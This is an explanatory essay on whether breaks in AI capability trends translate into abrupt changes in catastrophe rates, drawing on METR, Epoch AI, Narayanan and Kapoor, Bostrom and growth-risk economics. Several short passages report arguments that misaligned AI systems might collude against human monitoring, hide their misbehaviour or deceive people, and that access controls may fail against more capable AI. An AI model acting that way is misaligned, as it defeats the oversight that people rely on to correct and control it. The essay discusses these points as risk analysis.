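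In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to 13 of these models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways to fit the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

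Much of that factor comes from how little loss improved before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's loss after almost three years. When the earlier slope is close to zero, even moderate progress afterwards is a very large multiple of it.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that several delayed gains simply arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then used computing power that had been waiting for them. The loss would fall quickly while the company caught up and more slowly after that.

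Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, gives this some support. Anthropic's loss had continued to fall before 2026, and METR sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, according to Techkoll. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels and slopes are not directly comparable.

The shape of OpenAI's curve could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz attributes this worry to the philosopher Toby Ord but doubts it. OpenAI has said that its held-out dataset is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published figures don't correct for that change, they could hide some progress in 2024, but this would make the old trend look too flat without creating a sharp fall two years later. Newer models may also train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. However, Ivanov found in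 *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that testing on code rather than ordinary web text made little difference for openly available models.

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar measure, broke from trend when OpenAI's loss did. According to Techkoll, METR staff hypothesized in a December 5 research note that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Under this hypothesis, that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and the balance between it and pretraining has shifted over time at OpenAI. The indices may also have become less sensitive at the top. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

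### No natural unit

The slope of a capability series depends on its scale, and no one knows the right scale for general ability. If the best scores in six successive years are 100, 105, 110, 120, 130 and 140, the yearly gain doubles after the third year. If every point above 110 counts as only half a point, the scores become 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 125. The models stay in the same order, but the break disappears. Rescaling could also create a break in a straight series.

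Item response theory sets the scale by assuming that test scores follow a particular S-shaped function of ability. A different function would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The claim that AI gained 15 points a year instead of 8 therefore depends on the assumption that a point near 150 represents as much ability as a point near 120.

The time horizon is measured in minutes of human work, but equal multiples of it are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

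This correction probably strengthens the 2024 break. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes at the end of 2024. Frontier models passed through the easier range of horizons before the October 2024 break and have been in a harder range since. Measuring the horizon in units of difficulty would therefore make progress before the break look slower and increase the contrast with later years.

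The different dates when OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends steepened also limit what a change of units can explain. OpenAI's trend steepened at a score of around 130. Anthropic passed that score in mid-2024 with no visible change of pace, and its trend steepened at around 147 in late 2025. Compressing the scale above 130 would straighten OpenAI's line but make Anthropic's bend downward. No single rescaling can straighten both, so if nostalgebraist has the dates right, at least one company's pace really changed.

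### Compute, loss and capability

The ECI's slope nearly doubled in 2024 without a matching change in training compute, whose trend had broken around 2010. OpenAI's loss also showed no break in 2024, but it did in 2026, when the ECI had none. Inferring a change in the rate of catastrophe from AI trends assumes that a break in one series brings a break in another. That assumption fails here even between measurements of the same models, before they are compared with deaths or economic damage.

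Pairs of individual models show the same mismatch. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so does not affect that loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but Epoch AI scores the first at 130 (134 for its October 2024 version) and the second at 142. Changing the units cannot remove the mismatch, because any formula that converts loss into capability gives models with equal loss the same score.

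Ivanov estimated how much progress the loss leaves out. He took 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted

ECI = α + β × loss + γ × release date.

The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the best open models' overall gain of 13.3 points a year. An open model from July 2026 would score about ten points higher than one from January 2025 with the same loss, which is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models.

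## Why might a capability break leave the harm rate unchanged?

A more capable model does no damage until somebody uses it, and other people then have chances to stop the harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest sceptical case based on these intermediate steps. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of technical progress is "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". Someone who agreed with them could accept that every break in the ECI and in METR's time horizon is real and still expect the rate of catastrophe to stay the same.

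In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting what AI would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that his technical predictions proved very accurate, while his predictions about social effects were on the whole wrong even in direction, as he has conceded. This is a single case, but it gives some support to the view that foreseeing AI's capabilities is not enough to foresee their effects.

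### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AGI is not a milestone* defines capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and power as the ability to modify the environment. Capability is a property of the AI system, while power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. Suppose a company runs two copies of one model, one in a chat window and the other with control of the company's bank account. Both have the same ECI score, but only the second can empty the account.

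They think that discussions of AI risk often mix up what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", for example, includes both proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials and directing experiments, which require someone's permission. However clever it is, an AI system can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society doesn't let it run large experiments on people.

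Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a loss of human control would take two steps. Growing capability would have to give AI systems power, and the systems would then have to use it against human interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is very hard to prevent, so they work on alignment, which means getting the systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would block the first step with ordinary engineering. A company can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it passes a set limit.

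The distinction between capability and power seems sound for measurement, because benchmark scores don't measure what a system is permitted to do. But power may still grow with capability, because a more capable system is more useful with access to accounts and equipment, which gives people a reason to grant it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, and the prescription lowers the catastrophe rate only if people follow it.

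### Four factors

A simple model of deliberate misuse separates the steps between capability and catastrophe:

λ = A × p × q × k.

| Factor | Definition | Example: an attack on hospital computers | What could inform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attempts per year | Criminals set out to break in with AI's help | Police records and developers' reports of abuse |
| p | Chance that an attempt succeeds technically, meaning that it would work if nobody resisted | The attack code works on a copy of the system | Benchmarks and other capability tests |
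| q | Share of technical successes that defences fail to stop | The hospital has not fixed the flaw, and no one cuts off the intruder | Exercises against live defenders and investigations of real attacks |
| k | Share of the remaining successes that become catastrophic | The attack spreads to hospitals nationwide and patients die | Records of how losses vary in size |

The product A × p × q is the number of harmful events per year (ν in the insurers' formula), and k is the probability that a loss exceeds the chosen severity.

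A benchmark mainly provides evidence about p, and that evidence is often weak. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of law much more than the practical skills of a lawyer. A test of hacking or biology can also measure knowledge more than practical skill. Even a perfect measure of p would leave A, q and k unknown.

The formula can also describe accidents if A counts the occasions when people rely on AI for something dangerous and p is the chance of a serious error. A more capable AI may then *lower* p. But the formula fits some harms badly. Narayanan and Kapoor write that most observers were surprised when chatbots flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Nobody had tried to cause harm in those cases.

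Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack with AI's help, 1% of attempts succeed technically, 10% of those get past the defences, and 1% of those become catastrophic. That makes one harmful event a year and one catastrophe a century. If a better model doubles technical success to 2%, but better defences halve the share that gets through to 5%, both rates stay the same. The other rows below start from the same invented figures and change one factor each.

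| Scenario | Attempts | Technical success | Past defences | Catastrophic | Catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Success doubles, defences improve | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Only success changes | 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Only defences change | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 1% | 0.005 |
| Only attempts change | 5,000 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.05 |
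| Only severity changes | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 3% | 0.03 |

The largest rise in the table comes from the number of attempts, which no benchmark measures. A harm series could therefore break from its trend while every capability series stayed on trend, for instance if an existing tool became free.

The arithmetic doesn't favour either camp. A break in p can leave λ unchanged, but the cancellation in the second row requires defences to improve by exactly the right amount. Capability could also raise several factors at once. An easier tool may lead more people to try, and a stronger one may let each attacker do more damage. If a new model doubled each of A, p and k, the rate would rise eightfold, and defences would have to cut the share getting through from 10% to 1.25% to cancel the rise.

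### When something else is the bottleneck

Greater capability has little effect on p when most attempts already succeed technically. If 90% of fraudulent emails are persuasive enough to work on an unprotected target, perfect writing can raise the success rate by only a ninth.

An attempt may also need something that the model cannot supply. In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Suppose that half of would-be attackers could find the right information without AI, and that 1% of those who have it could do the laboratory work. A model that gave everyone the information would double the technical success rate from 0.5% to 1%. Better information would then leave p at 1% until more attackers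 could do the laboratory work. A model that could also coach people through that work would remove this limit, so the argument depends on which skills AI lacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the bottleneck for accidents, and for most economic effects, is diffusion, in which a technology spreads through society and people change how they work. Companies have to turn a model into products, people then have to learn when to trust them, and organisations and laws may have to change. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

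Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the sepsis.

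The usual reply is that AI has spread very quickly, and this reply rests on data. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in the summer of 2026, although it had hoped to get there early in the year, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By late September the company counted 1.2 billion a week (OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts adoption of generative AI at nearly 53% and finds that it reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. In the United States, 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 used it at work or at home, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports in *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

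Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count people who have tried a product but don't measure how much they use it. By one estimate, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after reasoning models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Those figures are old, and OpenAI's data in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) show people using ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time.

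Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of US firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. Slow adoption by organisations should limit accidents in hospitals and power companies more than it limits misuse by individuals.

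The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may have no good AI tool for sepsis, but in a study the group cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap. Neither figure measures harm to patients, and second opinions may well prevent some harm.

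For catastrophes, the average adopter seems to me to matter less than the extreme one. I think the group's general point is right in that respect, and it doesn't take a survey to show it.

Cotra makes the same point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her debate with Narayanan. She says that the most conservative users determine when AI has taken over every job, but anyone could cause the first explosive consequences, and regulation does not hold back illegitimate uses as it does helpful ones. She offers an argument rather than a measurement, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept an important part of it. They write in their later essay that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, so their case on misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence.

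*AI as Normal Technology* describes what its authors consider the median outcome. A median forecast is little help in estimating the rate of rare events, because the median year has no catastrophes whether the rate is 0.01 or 0.05 a year.

### When defences improve too

The same advance that helps an attacker can help a defender. Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of strange inputs into software until it fails. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They became mainly defensive tools, because defenders fund much of their development and have deeper access to the systems under test. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing of open-source software. In the four-factor model, p rose for attackers, but q fell because defenders found and fixed many of the flaws first.

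Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to act on q because they doubt that developers can make a model refuse every harmful request. A marketer and a fraudster can send a model the same request for a persuasive email, with nothing in it to distinguish them. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. For biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

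How well this works varies by field. In the 2025 debate with Cotra, Narayanan thought that cybersecurity was in a fairly good position but that the world was in a terrible one on pandemics, even without AI. He said he had not seen evidence in any field that attackers gain more than defenders as capabilities rise, and that such evidence would persuade him that some level of capability is too dangerous. He also wanted better measurements. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a US defence research contest that ended in 2016, automated systems attacked and defended against one another in seconds. Unlike a benchmark without a defender, a regular contest of that kind would provide information about p and q together.

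Timing is a problem for the sceptic here. Attackers can use a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital has to find money, staff and time to install new defences. Slow diffusion protects people from some accidents, but it also delays the fall in q. Suppose that technical success starts to double every two years, and that four years later defences start to halve the share getting through at the same pace. The catastrophe rate quadruples in those four years and then stays at four times its old level for as long as both trends last, so the slope break in capability produces a level break in harm even though an equal slope break in defence follows it.

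An average can also hide weak targets. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and face real risk. If 800 of the 1,000 attempts are against well-defended targets, where 7.5% of technical successes get through, and 200 are against weak ones, where 20% do, the average is 10%. If better defenses then cut the share to 1.25% at the strong targets but it stays at 20% at the weak ones, the average falls to 5%, which is just enough to offset a doubling of technical success. The total stays at one harmful event a year, but the number at weak targets doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If catastrophes come mostly from attacks on hospitals and power grids, the catastrophe rate nearly doubles even though the total number of incidents stays the same.

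Other replies concern AI systems much more capable than today's. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and access controls are useful while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail later. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which stops common criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Cotra adds that misaligned AI systems might cooperate, and people could then not rely on some of them to guard against the rest. If either is right, q depends on p, and a large enough rise in capability would defeat defences that had worked until then. Both replies rest on argument, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that AI will improve the detection of deceptive systems at least as fast as it improves deception.

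### When people restrict deployment

Developers can restrict access to a dangerous model, and users can refuse to give it much power. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restricting access delays misuse by a few months at most, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Defenders can use the delay to prepare, but it doesn't permanently stop a capability break from affecting the misuse rate.

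Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about limits on what AI systems are allowed to do, because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable. Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They believe safety helped cause these results. But the comparison covers only a few companies, and a car crash is easy to trace to the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a case where harm was hard to trace, competition pushed companies towards stronger recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. They also leave out military AI, which is one of the likelier routes to mass death.

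People already give considerable freedom to AI agents, systems that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which means that many still supervised it but in a different way.

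Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). These figures support the sceptic's view of typical actions, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions. If agents took ten times as many actions and the irreversible share halved, that number would rise fivefold. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests.

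*How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,436 publicly listed agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Most of the tools that change something outside the model are for medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, but some carry out financial transactions.

In the Claude Code data, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, and the company concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that power does not automatically follow capability. It also means that users could give existing models much more power, and harm could then rise without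 a new break in capability.

The evidence that commercial pressure will override restrictions consists mostly of examples. The AI Futures Project points to xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. The group also notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies that year. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, which shows that companies see a market for greater autonomy. We can't tell from these examples how often companies resist such pressure, or how much harm follows when they give in.

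Cotra asked Narayanan how he would respond to data from inside AI companies showing that staff deferred to AI across many kinds of work and let it make purchases and move large sums. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Anthropic has published a small part of such data. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff gave Claude Code more control over programming work, which is still far from giving it control over the company's money.

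## How could rising capability change the harm rate abruptly?

The harm rate can change abruptly even if capability stays on its trend. Success at a difficult task often goes from very rare to routine over a narrow range of skill, so steady progress through that range makes the success rate jump. For example, if an attack needs 20 steps in a row to work, an AI system that gets each step right 70% of the time completes it about once in 1,250 tries. At 90% per step it succeeds about once in eight tries, and at 97% more than half the time.

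An S-curve describes this pattern. Let C be a model's score on an imaginary capability index, and let the chance that an attempt succeeds technically be

p(C) = 1/(1 + e^(−(C − 150)/2)).

The chance is one half at the midpoint of 150, and the width of 2 sets how steep the curve is. In this example, C starts at 130 and rises by exactly 10 points a year. The table uses the misuse model's invented starting values for the other factors: 1,000 attempts a year, 10% of technical successes getting past the defences, and 1% of those becoming catastrophic.

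| Year | Index | Chance of technical success | Harmful events per year | Catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 140 | 0.007 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 160 | 0.993 | 99 | 0.99 |

The chance of success rises about 11,000-fold between 130 and 150, even though the capability index rises in a straight line. Testing the index for structural breaks would reveal none. An unbroken capability trend therefore doesn't guarantee a steady harm rate, though the sceptics are right that a break in capability need not cause a break in the harm rate.

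### Harm-free years

On this curve, the expected number of harmful events before the index reaches 140 is 0.13, so there is an 87% chance of seeing none. If the midpoint were at 200, seeing none would be almost certain. Someone who began by thinking the two midpoints equally likely would still give the midpoint of 150 a 47% probability after seeing no harm, so the harm-free years are weak evidence about whether the threshold is one year away or six.

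The lack of AI catastrophes since 2010 is therefore weak evidence about models more capable than those in use so far. This problem affects Steinhardt's base rate less, because wars and plagues have causes that continue regardless of AI. Crossing an AI capability threshold would add a new source of catastrophe, but the count of past catastrophes would still be correct.

A faster capability trend mainly makes the index reach the threshold sooner. At 20 points a year, the index gets from 130 to 150 in one year instead of two. People also have less time between the first harmful event, which serves as a warning, and the first catastrophe. At 10 points a year, the chance that a harmful event has occurred reaches 50% when the index is at about 143. The chance that a catastrophe has occurred reaches 50% at about 157, about 16 months later. At 20 points a year, that gap is less than 12 months. But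 a model that scores 145 is equally dangerous at either speed, because p depends only on C.

### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that a dangerous threshold may lie ahead. In his vulnerable world hypothesis (2019), he compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects), but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to a forum post, *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

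According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or something equally bad, such as the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Today, 15% of humanity is 1.2 billion people, and Steinhardt's curve would put events of that size at about 0.0013 a year. In what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, there is no effective global government, and people have diverse motives, with a few wanting mass destruction.

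His simplest case is "easy nukes", a world in which people could make nuclear weapons from common materials. The danger there depends on how many people are able to act. If each of N capable people has a chance m of trying, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − m)^N.

If m is one in a million, an attempt has a 0.1% chance of happening when N is 1,000 specialists and is almost certain when N is ten million ordinary people. An AI model that taught anyone to do a specialist's work could raise N this much even if nobody invented a new weapon. The risk would fall again only if governments learned to intercept attempts or to prevent most people from getting the means.

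Bostrom's thought experiment makes such a vulnerability easy to imagine, but it includes no estimate of how close AI is to one. His hypothesis also doesn't specify a date, so decades without devastation do not count against it.

### When growth pays for safety

Economists have asked whether a society that grows richer would buy its way out of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a hazard rate δ, the chance per unit of time of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In their first model it depends only on the level of technology, A. The probability that civilisation survives indefinitely is

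S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, so X falls. If X was infinite to begin with, catastrophe was certain and acceleration cannot make it more likely.

In the S-curve example, about 14 harmful events occur between 140 and 150 points at a speed of 10 points a year, but only 7 at 20 points a year. However, the danger on that curve never falls, so a catastrophe eventually happens at either speed. Acceleration helps only when a safer region lies beyond the dangerous one. Stopping doesn't prevent a catastrophe in this model either, because the hazard then stays at the same level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a world sent back to its state in 1924. It would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the past century, and with enough repeats one of them would presumably end in disaster.

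Their second model gives a reason to expect the safer region. Consumption is A·x, where x is the fraction of possible consumption that society actually takes, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

For example, let α = 1 and β = 2. If technology quadruples and society spends nothing on safety, the hazard quadruples. If society consumes only half of what it could, the hazard returns to its old level and consumption still doubles. If it consumes only a quarter, consumption returns to its old level and the hazard falls to a quarter of its old level. Because β is larger than α, growth always allows society to have both more safety and more consumption.

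Whether people choose safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If it loses value quickly enough, the hazard rises, peaks and then falls, which economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as a "pivot to safety" that follows from fairly standard assumptions about utility. In the 2020 paper that introduced the model, Aschenbrenner argued that society may have no way to escape catastrophe in the long run if danger climbs steeply as the economy grows and each further round of research achieves much less than the last.

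The result also assumes that all influences on the hazard speed up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which they don't. Let the hazard be A·x, where A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2). The factor x represents protective policies and tools that improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. With k = 0.5, total risk X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. With k = 1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This case matches the worry that AI is accelerating while laws and institutions keep their usual pace, and the general argument for faster growth does not apply to it.

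The next version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), reaches a more qualified conclusion. It finds that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Slowing growth when it is below that rate sacrifices both consumption and safety, but above that rate there can be a trade-off between the two.

The economist Charles Jones assumed a trade-off from the start in his 2024 work on AI. In the simplest version, AI raises growth to g a year and carries a constant yearly extinction risk of δ. Society should keep using it as long as

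u(c)/(u′(c)·c) < g/δ,

where c is consumption and u(c) is the utility of a year of life. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At 10% growth and 1% risk, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If it is worth six at the start and utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, that point comes after 40 years, and society accepts a 33% chance of extinction on the way. If utility flattens faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of two instead of one), society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Jones's rule therefore depends heavily on how people value extra wealth, and because δ is constant it has no threshold.

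Risk may also come from developing new technology, rather than from the level of capability reached. In Jones's earlier "Russian roulette" model (2016), each new technology carries a one-time risk, so developing it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Speed does raise the total if experiments become more dangerous when people run many at once. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quotes the condition for faster growth to raise this kind of risk, which is that the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation. For instance, if the hazard rises with the square of speed, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard and halves the number of months, so total risk doubles.

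Wealth may not bring safety. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's original model on the grounds that technology plausibly drives the worst risks more than consumption does (the forum post *Summary* sets out his argument). The 2024 version partly answers him, because its hazard rises directly with A. But it still assumes that a single planner sets x for everyone, whereas competing companies and countries each gain from spending less on safety than the others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the turn to safety. An AI that ran the economy and had acquired fixed values before anyone recognised the danger could also prevent it.

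### Attack and defence at scale

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when attackers and defenders both gain resources. They argued that growing investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Software flaws provide a simple version. If a program has n flaws, each side finds any given flaw with chance r, and defenders fix every flaw they find, then attackers can expect to have

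n × r × (1 − r)

flaws to use. For a program with 100 flaws, that is 9 when r is 10%, 25 when r is 50%, 9 again at 90%, and only 1 at 99%. A steady, equal improvement on both sides would produce a rise in attacks followed by a fall.

The later fall happens only if defenders fix the flaws they find. If they fix only a share f of those flaws before an attack, the formula becomes n × r × (1 − f × r), and the number of usable flaws eventually falls as r rises only if f is more than one half. At f = 0.5 and r = 99%, attackers still have 50 usable flaws, more than at any lower value of r. A hospital that cannot afford to update its systems could therefore get steadily less safe while the same progress eventually protects a large software company.

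### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, capability itself could rise abruptly. METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before is the main public evidence that this has begun, though METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the feedback as

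Ḟ = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

F is capability, running from 0 for an AI that fully automates software engineering to 1 for an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. K is the developer's compute, which quadruples each year, and x is the share of that compute that goes to capability research. φ is how productive research is with the help of a model of capability F. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0. F takes 18 months to rise from 0 to 1, an estimate from the AI Futures Project.

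If quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research (ε = ½), the equation implies that F takes 15 months to complete the first half of its rise and three months to complete the second. F would cross a threshold in the second half with little warning, even for someone who had measured progress carefully for a year. This late acceleration follows from the assumption that φ rises tenfold, which is a judgement.

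Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that feedback can go this far. They argue in *AGI is not a milestone*, on their site AI as Normal Technology, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, and they list things that could hold back AI research: computing limits, the need to collect data from people and the physical world, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas. But they concede that unbounded self-improvement might be possible and might bring "some discontinuities in impact" even if AI spread slowly through the rest of society. They want early warning systems for such self-improvement.

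That concession matters because their case against sudden harm relies mostly on slow diffusion. An AI developer can use its own new model the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Permissions could still limit what the model does if the developer enforces them.

It is also uncertain what automated research would speed up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Offensive capabilities might then arrive before the defences against them. But if AI gets good at forecasting before it gets good at helping people build weapons, governments could use the forecasts to anticipate attacks. Chan and colleagues also stress that institutions already take years to understand a new technology,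 and that faster research does not by itself make institutions faster.

### The argument for pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capability could accelerate until people can't understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up.

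His argument compares two rates. Let the hazard double with every 10 points of capability and halve with every unit of safety progress. If capability rises by g points a year and safety by s units, the hazard changes each year by a factor of

2^(g/10 − s).

With one unit of safety progress a year, the hazard stays constant if capability grows by 10 points a year, doubles annually if it grows by 20, and falls by about 29% annually if it grows by 5. A break in capability growth matters here if safety progress doesn't speed up to match it. A company could also lower the hazard without slowing capability growth if its safety research became productive enough.

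Slowing capability growth reduces the hazard only if safety progress continues in the meantime. Amodei accepts this, which is why he thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then were too simple to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for alignment would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. If every unit of safety progress required models 10 points more capable, s would always equal g/10 and slowing down would not change the hazard. Amodei thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His judgement is informed by seeing the research, but he gives no measurement of s.

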